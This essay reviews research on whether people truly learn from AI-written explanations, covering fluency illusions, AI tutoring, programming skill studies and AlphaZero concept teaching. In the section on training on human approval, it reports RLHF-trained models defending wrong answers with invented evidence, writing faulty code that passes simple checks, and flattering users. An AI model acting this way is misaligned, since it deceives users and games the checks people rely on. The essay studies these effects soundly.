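Alignment researchers are much more like the medical students than like first-year undergraduates. But on a question that confuses the whole field, perhaps nobody has enough background to judge their own learning well, and a senior researcher may have to rely on the same cues as a novice.

Experimenters can study this more directly using the intermediate reasoning that many current AI models write before they answer. Some interfaces show users this "reasoning trace" or a summary of it. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test in *Explaining Too Much?*. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the full trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace beside the answer.

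People who saw summaries trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use, but they solved the problems no better than people who saw only answers. With a model that produced long, wordy traces, people who saw the full trace did worse. Participants in all three groups substantially overestimated their scores.

The answer-only group was overconfident too, so traces can't be the source of all the overconfidence. But Fernandes and colleagues did find a statistical link from traces to overestimation through how pleasant people found the AI, not how much they trusted it. They consider this consistent with an effect of fluency. The link is correlational, so it can't rule out that people who thought they were doing well enjoyed themselves more. Participants could also see the AI's answers throughout, and may have been judging their joint performance with the AI. Even so, the study suggests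 that asking readers whether an explanation helped is a poor test of whether it did, because people liked the summaries but gained nothing measurable from them.

### Answers within reach

People can also gain confidence from knowing where to find an answer. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on people who looked up explanations online. After searching, people rated their own ability to explain things more highly, even on questions unrelated to what they had looked up.

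The unrelated questions are important because reading about hurricanes gives someone good reason to feel better informed about hurricanes, but not about cheese. The effect persisted when searchers and non-searchers spent the same time on the same content. In another version, participants who had searched expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions, which makes it harder to argue that they were rating what they could do with the internet's help. The researchers also ruled out general overconfidence, and found that using a search engine produced the effect even when the search turned up nothing useful. Fisher and colleagues conclude that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

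In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated and extended the result in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching.

The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* makes a similar comparison with an AI chatbot. It divided 102 university students into three groups and gave them four questions. One group put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which returned answers the experimenters had checked in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and a control group received nothing. All the students predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations, and then rated them.

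The gap between students' predictions and their later self-ratings was largest in the chatbot group. Meyers's thesis shows that such gaps are hard to interpret on their own. But coders also graded the explanations, and students who had asked the chatbot wrote less accurate ones than those who were simply given the text. Both groups read the same text, so neither its clarity nor its correctness can explain the difference. Something about asking an AI and getting an answer made students both more confident and less accurate.

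The study's design can't show what that was. Students may have read less carefully because they could have asked again, or relaxed because they believed that an AI had written the answer. Each group had about 34 students, so the result also needs repeating in a larger study. If it is confirmed, it matters for anyone who hopes to learn from AI-written analyses, because most people will read them as replies to their own questions.

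### Does the feeling tell us anything?

A false feeling of understanding may be harmful because it can stop people from thinking further. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that a sense of clarity tends to have this effect. Nobody has time to get to the bottom of everything, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought about a matter enough. They treat confusion as a signal to continue and a sense of clarity as a signal that it is safe to move on. Nguyen calls the sense of clarity a "thought-terminating heuristic".

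If he is right, readers who feel that an argument is clear are less likely to find its errors. A reader who feels confused goes back over the argument and may find the faulty step, while one who finds it clear turns to something else. An author who wanted to mislead people could therefore use a flawed argument, as long as it felt clear early enough that readers stopped examining it before they reached the flaw.

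Nguyen thinks understanding comes with two recognisable feelings, which a misleading system of ideas can imitate. One is the epiphany, when scattered facts seem to fall into place. The other is a sense of facility, when a person finds they can quickly classify new cases and explain them to others. Conspiracy theories offer both. Once someone accepts that a hidden enemy is at work, they can explain almost any event, and the world feels more manageable.

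This is a problem for new-case tests, because conspiracy theorists also constantly apply their theories to new cases. But a test has right answers, and a good one includes cases where the idea does not apply, such as the corroded button wire that also carries the agent's power supply.

Nguyen offers his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing, and he doesn't think people are foolish to rely on ease. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, whose analysis he cites, found that fluency is a useful guide to truth as long as people encounter more true statements than false ones. A small calculation shows how this works and how it can fail. Suppose a researcher comes across 100 analyses, half of which are right. Of the 50 right ones, 40 read easily, perhaps because authors who are clear about their subject tend to write more clearly. Of the 50 wrong ones, 20 read easily. An easy text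 is therefore right 67% of the time, since 40 of the 60 easy texts are right. Now suppose an AI rewrites all 100 so that every one reads easily. An easy text is then right 50% of the time, the same as the share of all the analyses that are right, so ease no longer helps the researcher tell which ones are right.

The AI in this example has removed a clue that readers used to have, though it added no errors. Readers who don't know the clue is gone will keep relying on it. The mathematician Terence Tao has a related worry about over-polished proofs.

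The philosopher J. D. Trout regards the sense of understanding as a kind of confidence, strengthened by hindsight, that bad theories can produce as well as good ones. Ptolemy, for example, placed the earth at the centre of the universe and was sure that the orderly lengthening and shortening of the days would make no sense if the earth were anywhere else. According to Nguyen, Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore such feelings and judge an explanation by whether the model behind it makes good predictions.

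Henk de Regt replied to Trout in *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004). He objected that Trout had dismissed understanding along with the feeling of it, though he didn't defend the feeling as a guarantee of anything. Scientists need skill to get from a theory to an explanation of a particular event. De Regt's test of this skill is whether someone can see roughly what follows from a theory without doing the exact calculation. For example, a person who understands the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see at once that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder.

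Trout and de Regt disagree less about the feeling of understanding than it seems from their papers. Neither takes the feeling as proof that someone understands, and a tester can check for the skill de Regt describes without asking anyone how they feel. Nguyen accepts Trout's advice for long projects that scientists and philosophers share across generations, but he thinks it is too demanding for one person who has to decide quickly.

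Experiments suggest that the feeling of understanding can be weak evidence when it comes from a person's own work on a problem, but can mislead when something else triggers it. Laukkonen and colleagues found in *Getting a Grip on Insight* (2021) that people's "aha" experiences while solving problems predict correct solutions. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), the same group induced the experience artificially by having people unscramble a word in a statement. Solving the anagram made people more inclined to believe the statement, even when it was false.

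That puts readers in a worse position than people who solve a problem themselves. Trout's remedy is also hardest to apply where a false sense of understanding matters most. A physicist with a false sense of understanding will sooner or later make a prediction that fails, but Nguyen notes that some subjects, such as ethics, have no such obvious test. Conceptual alignment research largely lacks one too.

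### Scientists who use AI

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility of similar illusions in science, basing this mainly on Keil's experiments with ordinary people.

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They describe three illusions among scientists who rely on AI tools. In the familiar illusion of explanatory depth, scientists believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe an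 AI tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, when it reflects the choices and data of the people who built it.

Clarifying analyses are especially likely to create the illusion of breadth because so many of them divide a question into cases. A reader who learns that "agent" can mean three things may understand all three perfectly, apply them correctly to new examples, and never wonder whether there is a fourth. A test on new cases would reveal this gap only if whoever wrote it had thought of the fourth meaning.

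Messeri and Crockett argue from existing research and did not measure illusions in working scientists. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly predicts that these illusions will increase as outside information becomes easier to get, and adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they believe its source is authoritative.

Heck (2026) is less worried about scientists in general. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, he argues that every causal explanation leaves something out, so incomplete understanding is normal, and that scientists who treat all explanations as provisional know this. He recommends using preregistration and formal models to find where one's understanding fails. Formal models can also help with conceptual work, since to write an equation such as the one for utility indifference, the author has to say what N is an average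 of. Preregistration helps less because it needs a prediction that data could contradict.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds they approve of more likely. If people approve of answers that feel clear and convincing, training will favour such answers whether or not they are right.

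Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, and compared answers from before and after RLHF. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. After training, people found the models' answers convincing more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and about 18 on the programming problems.

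Without being told to, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple checks people tried on them. The models were small even for 2024 and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much a current system would mislead a careful researcher. But the experiment shows that training can increase approval without increasing correctness, even when nobody intends it.

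Later evidence fits this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept such behaviour in check. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Further training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue by as much as 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make their statements less accurate. The researchers trained the models to persuade rather than to win approval, and they measured changes of opinion but did not measure understanding.

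On Nguyen's account, the deception can be unintended. In the same way, a very good pastry shop is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat healthily, although the baker means no harm. Nguyen borrows the philosopher A. W. Eaton's idea that if a feature survives because it has a certain effect, producing that effect is part of its function, whatever its designer intended. By that standard, if a way of writing survives training because it makes people feel that they understand, producing that feeling is part of its function.

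Agreeable text may be especially bad for confused readers. A confused person usually has to give up a mistaken belief, and reading that a long-held assumption makes no sense is unpleasant. Students at Harvard disliked the classes that taught them more. If readers reward the analyses that feel best, they may train an AI to leave their confusions uncorrected.

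## What can people do after reading AI explanations?

People's ratings of an explanation don't reliably show what they learned from it, so the useful experiments test people after taking the AI away. In some of these experiments, people who had used AI ended up less able than people who had worked alone, but in others they learned more than students in a very good class. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes the controlled studies as showing that AI help can improve performance on the task at hand while people's later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and that much depends on how the interaction is designed.

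### Reading a finished explanation

Ai and colleagues, who set out to test Michie's criterion, ran the experiment that most resembles reading an AI's analysis and then facing new cases. Their participants had to find the one broken gate in an electrical circuit. They could supply extra power at one point and see whether a bulb came on, and the best first test is the one that divides the possible faults most evenly. Suppose that any of eight gates might be broken. A test that separates four of them from the other four leaves four suspects whatever the result, whereas one that separates a single gate from the other seven will usually leave seven. Ai and colleagues scored each choice by how much information the test would give, measured in bits:

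H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of suspects in the smaller group. An even split has p = 1/2 and gives 1 bit, while separating one gate from seven has p = 1/8 and gives 0.54 bits. Because some circuits don't allow an even split, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available choice is always worth 1.

All 144 participants practised on example problems and got feedback on their answers. Forty received no explanations, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. Everyone then chose the first test to run in each of 15 new problems. These were split equally among circuits, clogged water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list, and halving the possibilities works for all of them. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. The study could have missed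 a modest benefit because the groups were small, but the explanations clearly didn't help much.

Before the trial, Ai and colleagues had three language models score these explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The models rated the AI-written explanations highly, above hand-made templates that had taught people a game strategy and helped them rediscover a sorting method in earlier experiments. But the AI-written explanations didn't work on people in the trial. This is also a reason to distrust experiments that use language models in place of human readers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that polished explanations of energy forecasts raised readers' confidence without improving their decisions, but its readers were language models.

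The expert's explanations may have helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first problem, those who read the expert's text scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on the circuit problems than those who had only practised, and 0.97 higher than those who read the AI's text. Ai and colleagues looked for this difference after finding no overall effect, and each group had only about twenty people, so the result needs further testing. They note that the expert's texts were brief and kept to the rule for choosing a test, while the AI's were better organised but wordier. Their explanation is that a text becomes a burden when understanding it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided. This is plausible for a rule as simple as "split the suspects in half".

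Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written guidance did help its readers, in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They studied tacit knowledge, which experts use but find hard to put into words. They took 320 excerpts from online maths tutoring, each ending with a child's mistake and followed by a novice's reply and an expert's, and gave them to GPT-4o. They asked the model to infer how the experts were thinking and describe it as a list of steps. For comparison, they had a three-step guide that an earlier team had written after interviewing four expert tutors.

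In the main experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths studied one of these guides or none, saw three worked examples, and then replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Novices without a guide scored an average of 0.84 points below the experts who had answered the same mistakes. The gap was 0.43 points with the guide based on expert interviews and −0.09 with the AI's guide, so novices who used the AI's guide scored about the same as the experts. When the model wrote a guide without seeing any tutoring, the gap was 0.48, so most of the benefit of the AI's guide came from what the model had found in the experts' replies.

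In this new-case test, the AI's text did better than the experts' own account of what they do, but nearly all of its advantage was in how caring the replies were. The two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness, meaning whether a reply led the child to find and correct the mistake. The AI's list had separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and finishing with encouragement, while the experts' guide mentioned encouragement only as one of ten possible strategies and motivation only as one of ten possible intentions. A novice who writes "Good effort!" because step 2 requires it is following an instruction and might not know when praise would be out of place. GPT-4o also both wrote the guide and scored the replies, so it may have scored them by its own idea of good tutoring, though Cho and colleagues got consistent results with other models.

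### Summaries and web pages

Most people read AI explanations as answers to their own questions, which they would otherwise usually look up with a web search. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared the two in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In one, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn about planting a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imagined friend who wanted to plant one. In another, 1,979 people each typed a single query and got the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary. A third compared Google's ordinary search with its AI Overview, so that everyone used a service from the same company.

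People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter and more like everyone else's, and recipients were less likely to take it. The difference remained when the chatbot's summaries came with live web links. Melumad and Yun think this is because people learn partly by finding sources and fitting them together, which a summary does for them.

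These experiments are large and their results agree, but they measured advice, and short advice may reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of knowledge. Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was. The summary readers also reported learning fewer new things. If they knew less, they seem to have noticed, unlike the Harvard students who sat through a smooth lecture.

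Smaller studies that scored knowledge more directly have not found the same deficit. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), students who learned about an unfamiliar topic from a language model scored higher for accuracy, on average, than students who used a search engine. The paper contrasts this with Melumad and Yun's result and suggests that the outcome may depend on the topic, the students' background and the grading method. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compared people who studied for 40 minutes from a book, the web or a chatbot. The chatbot users identified and connected the basic concepts in their concept maps about as accurately as the others, although the book readers may have remembered more later. This evidence suggests that summaries make people's writing thinner but not less correct.

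### Letting the AI do the task

Programming offers a stricter test, because a person either can or can't find the fault in a piece of code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone got instructions, examples and up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program keep running. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the full correct answer on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without the AI.

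The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores followed a bell curve, a typical programmer who had worked alone would outscore about three quarters of the AI group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The quiz covered the library's concepts, reading code, and finding errors in code, and the gap was widest on finding errors. Programmers who worked alone had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them without help, and Shen and Tamkin think this taught them to recognise errors.

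The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did with it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
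| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as the programmers who had no AI, while people who handed over the work scored far lower. The groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so perhaps those who wanted to understand the library would have scored well whatever they did. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a cause. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the 67% that people reached without AI. They seem to have lost nothing by using the AI, but apart from two people who scored 86%, there is little sign that its explanations taught anyone more than they would have learned without it.

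While Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understand a program they have just produced. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and for a third program only read a description of what it should do. The experimenter then planted errors in both of the participant's programs and in a finished version of the third, and asked the participant to find them. No participant knew beforehand that this test was coming.

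Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had written with the AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimate that each error took 32.5 seconds to find in a participant's own code, 41.6 in AI-assisted code and 87.2 in unseen code. Memory explains part of these differences, and people can remember what a line said without understanding it. Participants said they had spotted 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code.

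Using the AI seems worthwhile for an ordinary programmer, since it cut the average writing time from almost 25 minutes to under 15 and made the later search for errors only half a minute longer. But someone who wants to understand gains nothing from the ten minutes saved if they would have learned by writing. Someone who receives a finished analysis from an AI also has less to go on than the participants who used the chat assistant, who had written prompts, tested the result and sent it back when it failed. The reader's position is closer to that of the participants who were given code they hadn't seen before. Those participants missed a third of the errors, and about one in eight of the places they marked as wrong were fine.

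Participants who rated their understanding of their code one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20% less time per error. However, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings said they understood both programs equally well.

How much of the work an AI takes over may matter more than whether people use one. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website, some with a chatbot and some with a coding agent, which writes and edits files by itself. Students who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. By late 2026, agents do much of the programming at leading AI companies, and research agents would take over a comparable share of the writing and thinking.

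### Learning from an AI tutor

The best results come from AI systems that experimenters set up to teach. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared an AI tutor with the kind of active class that had outperformed a polished lecture at Harvard. The blogger garyliang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, writes that the experiment involved 194 students in an introductory physics course there, most in their second year. Students learned one topic in class and another at home with the tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. The advantage was 0.63 standard deviations, about as large as the loss that Shen and Tamkin measured.

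This result is impressive because the tutor was compared with an active class, which is much harder to beat than a lecture or a textbook. Miller called the result "shocking, and super exciting" because the course was already very well taught (Harvard Gazette, 2024). But the researchers recommend the tutor for students' first substantial introduction to difficult material, and would keep class time for higher-order skills such as advanced problem-solving. Understanding a research concept well enough to use it is closer to those skills than to a first introduction.

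Younger pupils did well too. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a study of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Whenever a pupil got the first question of a maths unit wrong, a website offered help before letting them try again. The help was a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a model that Google had trained for teaching. A human tutor read each of LearnLM's messages before it went out, and approved 76% with at most a character or two changed.

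The researchers measured success on the same question right after the help and on the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the previous one.

| Help received | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over the hints was almost 28 percentage points on the question that the pupils had just discussed, and 10 points on a topic that nobody had discussed with them. Measuring only the second try at the discussed question would have made the benefit look nearly three times as large. The 10 points are a gain on a new case without help, and the researchers are more than 99.9% sure that LearnLM did better than the hints. They are less sure that it did better than human tutors alone, with an estimated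 gain of 5.5 points and a plausible range from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 12.4. Since a person could rewrite any message, we can't tell from the trial how well the model would have done by itself.

Wider reviews suggest that good results are common but hard to predict. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement, with important caveats. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomised trials in which 955 students used language models as personalised learning aids. Theoretical knowledge improved by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, but results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. The review rates this evidence as very low certainty. *More polished, not necessarily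 more learned* describes undergraduates who reported more mental engagement when they used ChatGPT but then scored lower than students who had studied in the traditional way.

### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is who does the thinking. LearnLM was instructed to lead pupils to find their own mistakes, and it often kept asking questions after they had lost patience. Supervisors most often edited its messages to change the pace, and one described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to leave while the model was still asking how they had got it. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could, and their assistant gave working code to anyone who asked. Working hard at getting the AI to solve the problem isn't enough, though. The programmers who kept sending their code back to it for repair worked for 31 minutes, longer than anyone else, and scored the lowest.

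Length matters, but probably because it affects how much the reader is left to work out. Ai and colleagues' wordy explanations taught nothing measurable, while their expert's brief ones may have taught something. In Cho and colleagues' study, however, the model's guide had more steps than the experts' and worked better. When they limited the model to three steps, novices did no better with its guide than with the experts'. The experts' guide had only three steps, but two of them offered ten options each, so beginners had to choose among a hundred combinations with little help. A text that states one rule and explains when to use it can be useful whether it is short or long.

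There is little evidence on how prior knowledge affects what people learn from explanations. In the fault-finding trial, the expert's text seemed to help only people who had started well, as Boyd's example of the experienced boxer would predict. But in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group scored lower at every level of programming experience. People who knew Python still learned less about Trio, probably because those who handed the work to the AI never had to apply what they knew.

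Results also look better when the test is close to the help, as LearnLM's two measures show. Most of these experimenters tested people within minutes. Anthropic says its quiz can't show whether the difference lasts, and it may shrink as people gain practice or grow as they rely on AI for longer. Making sure that people take a test unaided also takes some effort. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings before they could trust the comparison.

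Finally, the studies compared AI with different alternatives. Shen and Tamkin's control group spent the session solving the problem themselves, which is one of the best ways to learn. In the LearnLM study, the comparison group received a hint. Whether a researcher should read an AI's analysis therefore depends on what they would do otherwise. If they would spend a week thinking hard about the question, Shen and Tamkin's programming results are the relevant ones. If they would otherwise never think about the question, even reading a summary is a gain.

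### From code and school maths to research concepts

None of these experiments tested people on a philosophical argument or an analysis from alignment research. The closest in subject is *Search or Chat?* (2026), in which people recruited online read about long-debated topics using either a search engine or a chatbot. The measures included how far participants expanded their arguments and how critically they reflected, which is closer to conceptual work than a quiz on facts. The two groups did not differ. In an exploratory analysis, people's intellectual humility and the strength of their existing attitudes seemed to matter more than which tool they used. That fits the idea that a confused reader has to be willing to give something up, but the experiment compared two ways of finding information, so it can't show how much people learned from either.

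The results on finding errors probably carry over best to conceptual analysis. A programmer looking for a planted fault and a researcher looking for a bad step in an argument both have to compare what is written with what ought to follow, and both can be fooled by something that looks right. People who had let an AI do the work were worst at finding errors. Programmers can also run their code, as many of Oertel and colleagues' participants did before handing it in. Readers of a conceptual analysis can't test it this way, so they depend even more on their own understanding of the argument.

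Other results may understate how useful AI explanations would be in research. Anyone can discover the fault-finding rule with a little practice and feedback, so an explanation could add little. By contrast, able mathematicians had thought about infinity for centuries without getting as far as Cantor's readers could get in an afternoon. When people working alone make no progress, an explanation can help far more, even if many readers fail to absorb it. Researchers who care about a question will also read more carefully than people paid a flat fee to write advice about vegetables. And most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best, such as GPT-4o. Newer models may write much better explanations, although they are also better at doing the whole task for people who would rather not do it themselves.

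The trials show that AI can pass on understanding that people already have, but the tutoring results are the hardest to extend to unsolved conceptual questions. LearnLM had the question, the pupil's wrong answer, and a note on the misconception behind it, which people could write because many earlier pupils had made the same mistake. This information let it choose questions that led toward a known answer. Nobody can write such a note for an unsolved question. An AI might still ask a researcher good questions, but it would have to diagnose the confusion itself, and no teacher could check its messages and correct the misleading ones.

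## Can people learn concepts that an AI has and no human does?

Chess and Go programs play far better than any person, and sometimes choose moves that contradict what coaches teach. In March 2016, in its second game against the former world champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo surprised both Lee and the commentators with move 37. In the 2023 talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim said that people can perhaps explain this move in hindsight, with pages of detail, but still don't quite know how to generalise from it to other good moves.

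### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search that tries out sequences of moves and replies. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, represented by a vector v. They measured how strongly a position shows the concept by multiplying each entry of v by the matching activation and adding the results. For example, if v is (1, 0,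 −1), a position with activations (3, 5, 1) scores 3 − 1 = 2, and one with activations (2, 9, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1.

To find a candidate, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that its search had rejected. If an idea motivates the preferred line, it should be at least as strong there at every step. So they looked for a v that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

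where z⁺(t) are the activations along the preferred line and z⁻(t) those along a rejected one. (For ideas about preventing something, the inequality is reversed.) Many vectors can meet these conditions, and the researchers took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, because most of its entries are zero and it carries little irrelevant information. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas that the program learned late.

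The researchers first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

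The novelty filter shows that a concept is easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human ones. It can't show that no human ever had the idea, and Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones. Other evidence suggests that strong chess programs don't simply reproduce human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

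### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, and no two received the same set. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the teaching. Nobody named or explained the concepts, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

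| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

There are no scores for the middle phase, when the players could see the solutions. The journal article gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but 7 out of 16 fits the gain it reports and the percentages in the team's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles in the first phase and 24 of 52 in the last. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two.

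In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which makes the detour worthwhile even though it seems to waste a move. White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. This sacrifice leaves White better off if the pawn has moved, but loses the game if it hasn't. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

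This was a new-case test, but it had no control group. The grandmasters might have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, and reply that such players look for unobvious moves anyway. According to the preprint, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. Such a player might only need encouragement to trust an idea they already had. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before taking the same test. The researchers ran this comparison on their machine pupils, and those trained on unrelated positions improved much less.

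The result is also less precise than the article suggests. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if eight gains are positive, three are zero, two are negative and they add up to 11, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. An average gain of 0.85 is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true gain could be small. Only one player studied each concept, so when a player failed to learn one, we can't tell whether the concept was too hard or the player had a bad day. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

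The experimenters struggle to say what the grandmasters learned. They describe one concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies. The players may therefore have gained an ability that nobody can yet put into words. Such an ability is enough for playing chess, but for deconfusion people must also be able to state a distinction and argue about it.

### A strategy that people kept after the machines left

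A larger experiment with a much simpler task had the control group that the chess study lacked. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to move through networks of linked points. Each link added or subtracted points from a participant's score, and participants had ten moves. Someone who avoided losses could collect at most 2,000 points (10 × 200). Someone who accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each and collect up to 2,650 (7 × 400 − 3 × 50).

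The researchers set up 30 populations of five generations, with eight players per generation. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had trained on 1,000 networks. Later players saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They watched that player's solution, copied it, tried the same network themselves and saw how they compared. After four rounds, they solved new networks alone.

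Of the 600 people in the populations without machines, one discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations with machines, 90% of the first learners chose to learn from a machine. In nine of these populations, at least one person in every later generation used the machines' strategy, long after the machines had gone, while the other six lost it. When people wrote down how they played, between 30% and 50% of each generation in the populations with machines described accepting losses, compared with almost nobody in the populations without them.

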